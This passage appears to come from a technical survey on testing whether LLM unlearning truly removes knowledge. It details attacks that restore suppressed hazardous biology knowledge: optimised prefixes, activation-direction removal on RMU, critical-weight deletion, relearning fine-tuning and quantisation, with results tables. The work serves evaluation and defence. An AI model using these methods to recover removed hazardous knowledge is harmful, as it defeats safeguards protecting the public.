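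Losing access to the test questions or the target thus weakened the attack, but losing access to the unlearned model made little difference. Yuan and colleagues stress this second result, reporting that suffixes found without using the unlearned model recovered knowledge for about 55% of questions (the abstract gives 55.2% and the introduction 54%). But in their main results, NPO lowered the same base model's score on forget-set questions only from 76.9 to 40.3, so much of the knowledge was still available without a suffix. The attacker in the right-hand column also needs the original model's weights, and could have asked that model the questions directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that suffixes transfer between models than that an outsider could find them.

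The result may also depend on the defence. Yuan and colleagues then trained models during unlearning to withstand disturbances to their activations. Suffixes optimised on the original model gained little against these models, however long the search ran. It seems that withholding the weights can help once a developer has trained against this kind of attack.

The grid does not vary the attacker's knowledge of the method, because every cell used the same search. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of this knowledge on its own method, which shifts a model's activations on forget-set questions towards those it has when it says it cannot answer. The attacker knows which layers were changed and the exact shift, and subtracts it. After the attack, overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.000 for two models and 0.160 for a third. Shen and colleagues suggest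 that training never reproduces the intended shift exactly, so subtracting it does not restore the original activations. Full knowledge of a method therefore does not guarantee a good attack, but this test does not show what an attacker could achieve by using the same knowledge less literally.

### How the goal changes the test

Suppose a developer has removed 400 phone numbers, and an attack has a 0.5% chance of extracting each one. Mean recovery is 0.5%, which looks excellent. On average, though, two numbers leak, and if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

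$$1-0.995^{400}\approx 0.87.$$

For the person whose number gets out, the failure is complete, and it does not help them that the other 399 stayed hidden.

Now suppose that a hazardous task requires 12 facts, and an attack recovers each with a probability of 50%. Mean recovery is a hundred times higher than for the phone numbers, but the chance of getting all 12 is only about 1 in 4,000. Even at 90% per fact it is 28%. (The real risk is higher than this, because the attacker can look some facts up elsewhere, and an attack that recovers one fact probably recovers related ones too.)

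The worst-case recovered score averages over questions, which suits hazardous knowledge because the attacker needs many facts. For privacy, the tester should also look for the worst result for any single record and report how many records leaked. Xu and colleagues' benchmark includes 200 invented personal profiles, with questions such as which street a certain man lives on. Their main measure of forgetting combines averages over the whole forget set and compares them with those of a model that never trained on it, so a model could score very well while still leaking one address.

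The attacker's goal also affects how much a single success proves. A model is unlikely to produce the right house number and street name by chance, so one correct address is strong evidence that it retained the data, unlike one correct answer to a four-option question.

Some attackers want to learn what a model was made to forget, not recover the answers. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts*, the attacker tries to identify the forgotten person or thing and reconstruct the forgotten questions. Unlearning could make this easier if the model behaves strangely on exactly the topics that someone wanted removed. A test that only checks whether the answers can be recovered would miss this leak.

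### Recovery by accident

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own material with no interest in what its developer removed, but they may restore it anyway. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) showed that fine-tuning on harmless public information recovered unlearned knowledge across several datasets. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) used ordinary web pages to fine-tune models that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU or another method, LLMU. Accuracy returned to about the original model's level, and in most cases 100 training steps were enough.

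Not every test finds that harmless fine-tuning restores forgotten knowledge. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text stayed well below the original model's accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The choice of data may explain part of the difference. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect to syntax, with data bringing back forgotten text when its sentences have a similar structure, whatever their subject. If that is right, a company cannot tell whether its data is safe by checking the subject matter. The amount of training also differs between studies, so a single run that recovers little does not show that harmless fine-tuning is safe.

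Knowledge can also come back without any training. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and people routinely use it to run large models on modest hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent and NPO, with and without retain losses, on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The versions with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after quantisation to 4 bits.

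The cause is rounding. In a simple form of quantisation with $N$ bits, each weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where the maximum is over a group of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.31 to 0.33. With 4 bits the step $\Delta$ is 0.1, so both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, the values become about 0.313 and 0.331, and most of the change survives.

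*QUAIL* (2026) notes that changes smaller than half a step have a significant chance of being rounded away like this. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of size $\delta<\Delta$ moves it across a boundary with probability $\delta/\Delta$. When the change is a hundredth of a step, about 99 weights in 100 round to the same value as before unlearning.

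Unlearning makes small changes to a model because large ones damage its general ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that the MUSE benchmark used a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). The original training of Llama 3 8B used $3\times10^{-4}$, thirty times as much. They tried larger steps, confined to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This reduced recovery, but the results were unstable and depended heavily on the settings.

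Some developers of newer methods now test whether quantisation restores the removed knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on MUSE or WMDP, though 4-bit models lost some general ability. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantisation raised the score for remembered knowledge of news articles from about 19 to 29 but lowered it for books. Shen and colleagues expected LUNAR to hold up because it changes a few weights heavily instead of many weights slightly. At 4 bits, overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.007 to 0.167 on one model and did not rise on the other two. Resistance to quantisation therefore looks achievable, though the methods' own developers ran all these tests.

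### Should a method answer for attackers it excluded?

According to Łucki and colleagues, RMU's threat model assumes only black-box access. They tested RMU with white-box access and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Shen and colleagues ran three white-box attacks on LUNAR, none of which involved fine-tuning, and said such attacks are less of a concern when the model is closed.

There is a reasonable case for judging a method only against the attackers it was meant to stop. Someone who can change the weights freely can also train the model on textbooks, so no method could prevent every attack that changes the weights. Recovering knowledge with white-box access also does not show that a chatbot customer could recover it. Łucki and colleagues note that other researchers, who ran black-box tests of RMU at about the same time, recovered only moderate amounts of knowledge.

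But the weights of a closed model can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023 after the company had offered them only to approved researchers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models without giving them the weights. The provider can screen uploaded data for dangerous material, but the data used in benign relearning may contain nothing suspicious. Quantisation can restore unlearned knowledge even if no outsider touches the weights, because the developer may compress the model to save money and serve that version to the public. A text-access test on the full-precision model would not detect the restored knowledge.

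The more basic reply is that the right test depends on what the developer claims. Black-box tests are the right way to check a claim that customers cannot extract the information. But a claim that the model no longer contains the information is about the weights, and Łucki and colleagues defend their white-box tests as evidence about that. The WMDP paper's case for unlearning over refusal training depended on this second claim. The paper also offered failed probes and a failed GCG search as signs of robustness. Both require white-box access, so a developer who relies on such evidence can hardly dismiss successful white-box attacks as out of scope.

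A company with a closed model can still claim only that users can't access the knowledge, without claiming that the model no longer contains it. Its evaluation then has to cover everyone who can reach the model, including any fine-tuning customers, and test the version it actually serves. The company also gives up the main argument for preferring unlearning to refusal training, because refusal training also leaves hidden knowledge in the model.

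## How much compute, data and tuning should the attacker be allowed?

Two testers can agree on who the attacker is and still reach opposite conclusions if one allows 50 steps of fine-tuning and the other allows 10,000. The worst-case recovered score $R_B(M)$ depends on the budget $B$, which covers training steps and tokens, the number and kind of examples, queries or guesses, the settings the attacker may try, random seeds, and how much general ability the attacked model may lose. Most papers specify only some of these.

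### What published tests have spent

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats, then tested how well the models resisted fine-tuning on such material. For comparison with their own attack, they collected the budgets of ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to extract biology knowledge from models with at least a billion weights. The ten include Łucki and colleagues' paper and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by Deeb and Roger (2024). The first authors of the other eight are Fan, Hu, Sheshadri, Che, Qian, Muhamed, Tamirisa and Qi.

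The table below adds two more tests. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) introduced an unlearning method called PRISM and also attacked it. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) introduced a framework for measuring how well models with public weights resist fine-tuning. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step.

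| Test | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Sheshadri | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fan | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Yan and colleagues | 400 | 4 | 150 | 600 |
| Che | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | at most 4,000 | 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Qian | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
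| Muhamed | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The largest budget is 5,000 times the smallest. Steps alone are a poor guide, since Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many as Tamirisa and colleagues but processed about a twentieth of the examples. The last column is itself an upper limit for the earlier papers, because O'Brien and colleagues recorded the largest value of each quantity in any experiment, and the largest batch may not have gone with the longest run. (Deeb and Roger's standard attack makes six passes over 628 examples, which is 942 steps at a batch size of 4, not 1,570.)

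### The price of the largest attack

A standard rule estimates the computation needed to train a model with $P$ weights on $D$ tokens:

$$C\approx 6PD.$$

Each token costs about two arithmetic operations per weight when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out how to change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.86 billion weights, and their attack used 305 million tokens, so one run costs

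$$6\times(6.86\times10^{9})\times(3.05\times10^{8})\approx1.3\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}.$$

Pretraining used 550 billion tokens, which by the same rule takes about $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations. The number of weights cancels out of the comparison, leaving

$$\frac{3.05\times10^{8}}{5.5\times10^{11}}\approx0.055\%,$$

or about one part in 1,800. (The actual pretraining runs used closer to $8.32PD$, mainly because the team saved memory by repeating some calculations. Against that figure the attack's share is about 0.04%.)

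The team reports about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs for these attacks. If that is the time for one run, each run takes 34 GPU-hours, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. One pretraining run took about 15,600 GPU-hours on H100s, a closely related chip, or about $47,000 at the same price. Twenty such attacks with different settings would use only about 1% as much compute as pretraining.

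Yan and colleagues' longest attack runs for 150 steps with a batch size of 4. If every example fills 2,048 tokens, that comes to 1.2 million tokens, about 1/250 of O'Brien and colleagues' total. Someone who has downloaded a model of this size and wants its hazardous knowledge could easily pay for either attack, so cost is no reason to stop at 150 steps.

### Is a small budget "conservative"?

Yan and colleagues stop there for a different reason. They assume an attacker with about the resources of an ordinary user of a commercial model, which they represent with one L40s graphics processor, and call the resulting evaluation "conservative but realistic". They argue that a method that fails against this attacker is unlikely to hold up against a stronger one.

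That argument is correct, and it follows from the definition of the worst case. An attacker with a larger budget can still run every attack that fits within the smaller one, so

$$B\le B'\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_B(M)\le R_{B'}(M).$$

But the inequality does not limit how much the larger budget can recover. The conservative choice is therefore a large budget when the goal is to show that a method is robust, as Yan and colleagues aim to show for PRISM, and a small one when the goal is to show that it fails.

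Their own results show how much the stopping point matters. They used PRISM to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, then fine-tuned it on samples from the same books. One score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and another measures how closely its answers to questions match the correct ones. Both run from 0 to 100. The table compares PRISM with the rival method that did best on their overall score. That method combines NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model by looking for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

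| Steps of relearning | PRISM, text | PRISM, answers | Rival, text | Rival, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| 75 | 5.4 | 16.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| Original model | 99.7 | 45.9 | 99.7 | 45.9 |

A tester who stopped at 50 steps would report that the attack had almost no effect on PRISM. At 100 steps, PRISM's score for answers has reached 72% of the original model's and is still rising by about 16 points every 25 steps. PRISM is still clearly better than its rival at preventing recovery of the exact text, but the two are nearly level on answers. We can't tell from these figures whether PRISM would keep its advantage on text at 1,000 steps.

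The same paper reports attacks that succeeded with a small budget. On news articles, 100 steps raised PRISM's score for exact text from zero to 56.0, close to the original model's 58.3. On the novels, RMU's score rose from 0.4 to 91.9 after 50 steps on 100 samples. If an attack this small recovers the text, the method has failed to make recovery require much compute or data.

Surviving attacks is even weaker evidence of unlearning when the attacks are few and light. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model unlearned by gradient ascent that withstood 4-bit quantisation, paraphrased questions, a fixed jailbreak prefix and five worked examples from the forget set. The paper rightly concludes only that the information stays out of reach of prompting and light modification.

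There is also a theoretical reason to expect that some methods will merely delay recovery. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, broke a model's activations down into separate directions and estimated how fast relearning undoes the changes along each. With $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance along direction $k$, $T_r$ for the number of relearning steps and $c$ for a constant, the recovered share is roughly

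$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r).$$

Xiao and colleagues propose unlearning along directions with low variance, where recovery is slow. If recovery time is inversely proportional to variance, relearning that undoes 90% of a change in 10 steps along one direction would take 1,000 steps along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. An attack limited to 150 steps would miss that recovery, but one allowed 10,000 would reach it. Xiao and colleagues also argue that an attacker could not reliably rebuild the low-variance changes even with unlimited steps, because the training signals along those directions cancel out, but only a long attack can test this claim.

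### Examples that teach the answers

More training can also teach the model the answers if the data contains them. Suppose a fine-tuning set includes the sentence "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948". After training on it, a model would give the correct date whether it had only suppressed the fact, lost it completely or never learned it.

Two of the attacks above have this problem. Yan and colleagues trained on samples from the forget set and then scored the model on that same set. O'Brien and colleagues trained on the WMDP biology papers, some of which were the source of the test questions. This worked for them because they wanted to find out how much training it takes to put the knowledge into a model that lacks it, but it would not suit a tester who wants to know whether unlearning removed anything.

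Counting the fine-tuning steps until the knowledge returns isn't enough to show whether it was removed because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody knows in advance how many steps would mean that it was hidden and how many would mean that it was gone. A method could also do well on this measure by making all fine-tuning slower.

They start instead from a definition of removal. Consider whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the final weights would have looked the same, apart from the randomness of training, whichever year was true. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

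$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Computing this for a language model is impractical, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Split them at random into five parts of 157 facts. Four parts form $T$, which the attacker will have, and the fifth forms $V$, which the attacker will not have.
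3. Unlearn $T$ and $V$ together.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
5. Test it on $V$, then repeat with a different part as $V$ and average the results.

Fine-tuning on $T$ can't teach the facts in $V$, so if accuracy on $V$ rises well above guessing, the knowledge must have been in the weights already. The attack works because unlearning treated both sets alike, and undoing its effect on one tends to undo it on the other. A good method $U$ therefore solves

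$$\min_U\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{T,V}\left[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right].$$

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format alone would not hide the knowledge. Their forget sets included historical dates, general exam questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they removed questions that shared information. For knowledge the model learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

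This rate is a ratio. Its numerator is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning on $T$, and its denominator is the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Dividing in this way allows for any boost that practice with the question format gives both models. But the ratio includes lucky guesses, so it is not the share of lost knowledge that came back. If the original model scored 65% and the attacked one 57.2%, the recovery rate would be 88%, while the share of the original's score above guessing would be

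$$\frac{57.2-25}{65-25}\approx 80\%.$$

A model that knew nothing at all would have a recovery rate of $25/65$, or 38%.

The protocol depends on training on $T$ revealing nothing about $V$, which Deeb and Roger checked using randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had not previously been trained on these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$, slightly above guessing but far below the scores on real facts.

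When the model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning instead, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but stayed below 35% for the other two methods. Benchmarks that add invented facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining, though this evidence comes from a single dataset.

A low score on $V$ would not prove removal. Deeb and Roger expect that a method could defeat their attack by hiding each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering one would not help recover the others. They tried to approximate this case with a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving others'. Unlearning had lowered its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%. The protocol also does not obviously work for skills such as programming, where practice on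 one half of the tasks helps with the other half.

The attack affects some methods more than others. Xiao and colleagues tested it on cybersecurity questions on which the original model scored 57.6%. It raised RMU's score from 28.7% to 54.6%, but raised the score of their own best variant, which lost almost nothing on MMLU, only from 25.9% to 31.6%. The attack therefore does not restore every model to its old score, at least when the method's developers choose the settings.

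### Queries and guesses

An attacker who only sends prompts pays in queries. Tests usually allow one answer per question, often the one the model produces by choosing the most probable token each time. Patil and colleagues (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, count an attack as successful if the correct answer $a_i$ appears anywhere in a set $C_i$ of $B$ candidates, and call $B$ the attack budget. Over $n$ questions the success rate is

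$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i\in C_i],\qquad |C_i|=B,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. The candidates may come from repeated queries or, for an attacker with the weights, from traces of the answer in the model's intermediate layers.

Their reason for allowing several guesses is that an attacker can often act on all of them. If a model reliably places someone's work address in a short list, that person would hardly agree that the developer had deleted it. The effect on the score can be large. Suppose a model gives the right address in 2% of its sampled replies. One query succeeds 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of $B$ independent samples is right is

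$$1-0.98^B,$$

which is 18% for 10 samples and 87% for 100.

The number of guesses to allow depends on the consequences of a wrong guess for the attacker. A login page may lock after a few failed passwords, but an attacker can send the same message to 50 possible email addresses with almost no penalty for the wrong ones. The tester also has to correct for lucky guesses. Someone who names 20 different years of the twentieth century will include the right one 20% of the time without any model, and four different guesses at a four-option question always include the answer.

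One well-chosen query can recover more knowledge than many ordinary ones. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares repeated sampling with an attack that tells the model which words in the question to attend to. The second attack recovered between 30.7% and 54.4% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average across six unlearning methods, nearly twice as much as sampling, using only the model's single most probable reply. A query limit is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's strength unless the tester also states how much effort went into writing the queries.

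### Settings, seeds and lost ability

The learning rate is usually the most important setting in fine-tuning. A rate that is too low barely changes the model within the allowed steps, and one that is too high wrecks it. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, each double the last, checked the model after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result. They searched more widely against RepNoise, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning, and reached about the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the undefended model. A tester who tried only one rate might have mistaken the effect of a poor setting for robustness.

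O'Brien and colleagues report one learning rate for their long attack and average the results of four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that used low-rank adaptation. The average fairly describes a typical run, but an attacker would use whichever of the four models recovered the most.

Taking the best of many runs overstates the attack's accuracy, because some runs score well by chance. Six learning rates and six checkpoints give 36 results. With two sets of 157 questions, each result has a standard error of up to 2.8 percentage points. If all 36 were equally good and their errors independent, the best would exceed the true accuracy by about 6 points. The real excess is smaller because all the runs answer the same questions. But Deeb and Roger did choose their settings by accuracy on $V$, which a real attacker could not do without the answers to $V$. An attacker could instead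 hold back part of $T$, tune on that, and use the best settings. A tester who does the same gets a fair score without weakening the attack.

The budget should also list the search for working attack settings separately from the attack itself. The first attacker may need 100 trials to find settings that work, but anyone who reads about those settings needs only one. Once somebody publishes the restored weights, later users can use them without running the attack.

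The last part of the budget is how much ability the model may lose, and it applies to both attack and defence. Deeb and Roger allowed unlearning to lower the model's accuracy on retained questions by at most 5%. They also tried much stronger unlearning, but on historical dates, fine-tuning could still recover knowledge after RMU, even when accuracy on retained questions had fallen to 25%.

A longer relearning attack can do less damage to a model's utility than a shorter one. In Yan and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter novels, the model unlearned with the rival NPO-based method scored 32.8 on retained knowledge before the attack, 8.7 after 50 steps of relearning and 60.7 after 100. A tester with a strict utility constraint would reject the 50-step attack and accept the 100-step one.

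The attacker's goal should determine how strictly a test requires the restored model to keep its general abilities. Someone who wants a home address doesn't need the model to do algebra, so a tester looking for privacy leaks has little reason to set this requirement at all. An attacker who wants help with a long technical project needs a model that can still reason.

### Why report a curve?

No single budget suits every attacker, so the most useful result is the recovered score at many budgets. Readers can then find the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about. Dahlgren and Muhamed similarly argue against testing only before and after an attack, because a model that withstands 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state.

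They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps, scoring each every 100 steps. Safety at step $t$ is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its mean accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral combines them:

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\times\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

The published values are all below 1, so the integral must have been divided by $T$ to give an average over the run. Multiplying safety and capability at each step prevents a model from earning a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another. It also gives low scores to defences that work by breaking the model. Llama 3 8B with the TAR defence came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the four-option questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model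 was probably often failing to give a valid answer.

Individual scores sometimes fluctuated during the attack, and some models recovered temporarily. An attacker can keep the best checkpoint, so a tester measuring the worst case should plot the highest score reached so far, which never falls.

Reducing the curve to one number discards much of its useful information. For example, two hypothetical models could both have a constant capability of 0.6 while their accuracy on the removed knowledge changes as follows.

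| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 33% |
| Model B | 30% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 36% | 33% |

Both models have an integral of $0.6\times0.67$, or about 0.40. Yet an attacker with 500 steps recovers most of model A's knowledge and very little of model B's. The integral averages over budgets, so it can hide the worst case just as a mean over attacks can.

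It also fails to separate resistance to tampering from a lack of hazardous knowledge. The highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest its carefully made training data may explain the result, but a model that had little hazardous knowledge to begin with would score well even if it offered no resistance. Among the larger models, Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, and at a capability of around 0.6, this gap of 0.005 corresponds to less than one biology question. The defended and undefended models also come from different releases of Llama, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the defence.

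Measuring an attack at a range of budgets can take little more compute than measuring it only at the largest, because one long run passes through all the shorter budgets. The early checkpoints may understate what a short attack can do, though, since the best learning rate for 10,000 steps is often too low for 100. The tester can tune the short attacks separately, and at the same batch size and example length, a hundred runs of 100 steps take no more training compute than one run of 10,000.

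## How are attacks fitted to a particular unlearning method?

A large budget is little help if the attack searches in the wrong place, and finding the right place means studying the method first. Tramèr and colleagues describe how they did this for image defences. They read each paper and its source code for reasons the defence might fail, wrote a loss function aimed at the likeliest weakness, ran the attack, and revised the loss when they saw what had gone wrong. For unlearning, the procedure comes to five steps:

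1. State what the method changes. It may alter a few layers, all the weights, or only a filter that sits in front of the model.
2. Find what its success depends on, such as a detector that recognises the topic or a disturbance that reaches the later layers.
3. Choose the simplest attack on that dependence.
4. Confirm the result on questions that played no part in designing or tuning the attack.
5. Check that the attack reveals old knowledge and does not add new knowledge.

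The last check guards against attacks powerful enough to produce knowledge the model has never seen. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language-model unlearning, describes one such attack.

### What RMU depends on

The study by Łucki and colleagues, which appeared in final form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, is the most detailed example of fitting attacks to an unlearning method. Its main target was the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, in which unlearning had changed only layers 5, 6 and 7.

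They began by chatting with the model. When they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, it gave sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and within a few lines was writing numbered lines of nonsense. Paraphrasing questions or translating them into less common languages made little difference.

They then compared the activations of tokens in a question about virulence factors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in exactly the same direction. After layer 7, nearly all the tokens from "vir" (the first piece of "virulence") onwards had similarities above 0.8 with one another. The tokens before it did not, and the original model showed no such pattern. With RMU, a keyword therefore triggers the model to distort almost everything that follows.

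RMU therefore works only if the switch trips and the distortion reaches the later layers. Łucki and colleagues attacked both steps.

### Removing the direction

The distortion has a common direction because RMU's loss gives it one, pulling every forget-set token towards the same vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The developer draws $\mathbf{u}$ at random, but an attacker can estimate its effect by averaging. At layer $l$, the attack computes

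$$\mathbf{r}_l=\mathrm{mean}\left[M_{new,l}(t)\right]-\mathrm{mean}\left[M_{orig,l}(t)\right],$$

where both averages run over tokens from prompts about the removed subject. Whatever differs from one prompt to the next mostly cancels out, and the shared push remains. While the model is answering, the attack subtracts the part of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}_l)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_l,$$

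with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_l$ for $\mathbf{r}_l$ scaled to length 1. As a two-dimensional example, suppose an activation was originally $(3, 2)$ and unlearning adds 40 along the second axis, making it $(3, 42)$. Removing the second component gives $(3, 0)$. The 3 comes back intact and the 2 is lost, but a real activation in this model has 4,096 dimensions, so losing one of them costs very little.

Direction removal raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 64.7%, about the same as the original model's 64.4%. The attack changed no weights, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.3%. Removing the direction at layers 5 to 7 was enough to fully restore accuracy on the biology questions, while removing it at layer 7 alone raised that accuracy to 56.7%.

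A model that had fully minimised RMU's forget loss should have resisted this attack. If every forget-set token had the activation $c\,\mathbf{u}$, subtracting one direction would leave the same vector for every token, with no information about the question. The recovery suggests that training added a large vector to the old activations without erasing them.

The attack also passes the check for new knowledge, because it makes the same kind of correction for every question and so can't supply a different answer to each. Łucki and colleagues also ran a version that did not use the original model. It compared the unlearned model's activations on hazardous prompts with those on harmless text, and recovered 52.5% when that text came from Wikipedia and 54.6% when it came from MMLU questions. This version lowered MMLU accuracy more, to between 52% and 54%.

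### Why a suffix failed and a prefix worked

Ordinary GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model's reply begin with chosen words. This target suits a model trained to refuse, because such a model tends to keep complying once it has started. Łucki and colleagues tested whether this also holds for a model unlearned with RMU by giving it the opening of a correct answer. Its output still degenerated into gibberish at every length of opening they tried.

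So even a perfect search would have failed, and more steps cannot fix this, because reaching the search's goal would not have restored the knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss function inconsistent, and found the same fault in several of the image defences' evaluations.

The adapted attack uses a different goal. It looks for a string $q$ that makes the unlearned model process a question $x$ as the original model would. In simplified form, the loss is

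$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\sum_{l\in\{5,6,7\}}\sum_i w_i\left\|M_{new,l}(t_i\mid q,x)-M_{orig,l}(t_i\mid q,x)\right\|^2,$$

where the $t_i$ are tokens of the question and of the text after it. The weights $w_i$ favour early tokens, because the distortion spreads from them. If the loss reaches zero, the switch has not tripped.

The string also has to come before the question, because a token's activation in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. Using the same prefix for every question raised RMU's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

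In a related experiment, altering the questions worked much better when the diagnosis guided the changes. Łucki and colleagues first inserted stray characters at regular intervals to try to disguise the keywords, and RMU's score hardly moved. They then used the direction they had found to locate the tokens that triggered RMU, and altered only those. When both models read these altered questions, RMU scored within 2.2 points of the original model. (This is the gap between the models, not a recovered score.) The same altered questions raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, by up to 29%.

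### The results side by side

Łucki and colleagues also trained two models from Zephyr-7B. They trained one with NPO and a retain loss, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of safety training, to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. DPO is not designed to remove knowledge, so the second model shows what an attack recovers when a model has only been trained to refuse.

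| Accuracy on WMDP biology | Untouched model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Deleting critical weights | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimised prefix | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Direction removal | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
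| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| *MMLU accuracy before any attack* | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

(The DPO column may be slightly low. An appendix gives 56.1% for direction removal on that model, and the main text gives 56% for reading its intermediate layers.)

The retain-set result is the hardest to explain as new learning, because the retain set by definition contains none of the removed knowledge. Yet ten examples from it restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 66% of that lost to NPO and 80% of that lost to DPO, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. The RMU model gained 31.7 points, or about 400 more correct answers, which ten examples on other topics could hardly have taught it. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

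Deleting critical weights works on a similar principle to direction removal. The attack finds and deletes weights that matter for text on the forbidden subject but not for MMLU. These were only 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. Deleting them raised accuracy by more than 10 points in each case, so some of these weights must have been suppressing the answers.

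RMU's good score against attacks that read the answer from intermediate layers is misleading. In the original model, the answer becomes readable at about layer 19. RMU scrambles the activations at layers 5 to 7, so the later layers probably never compute a readable answer. The attack fails even though the weights still contain everything needed to produce the answer.

### Why NPO held up better

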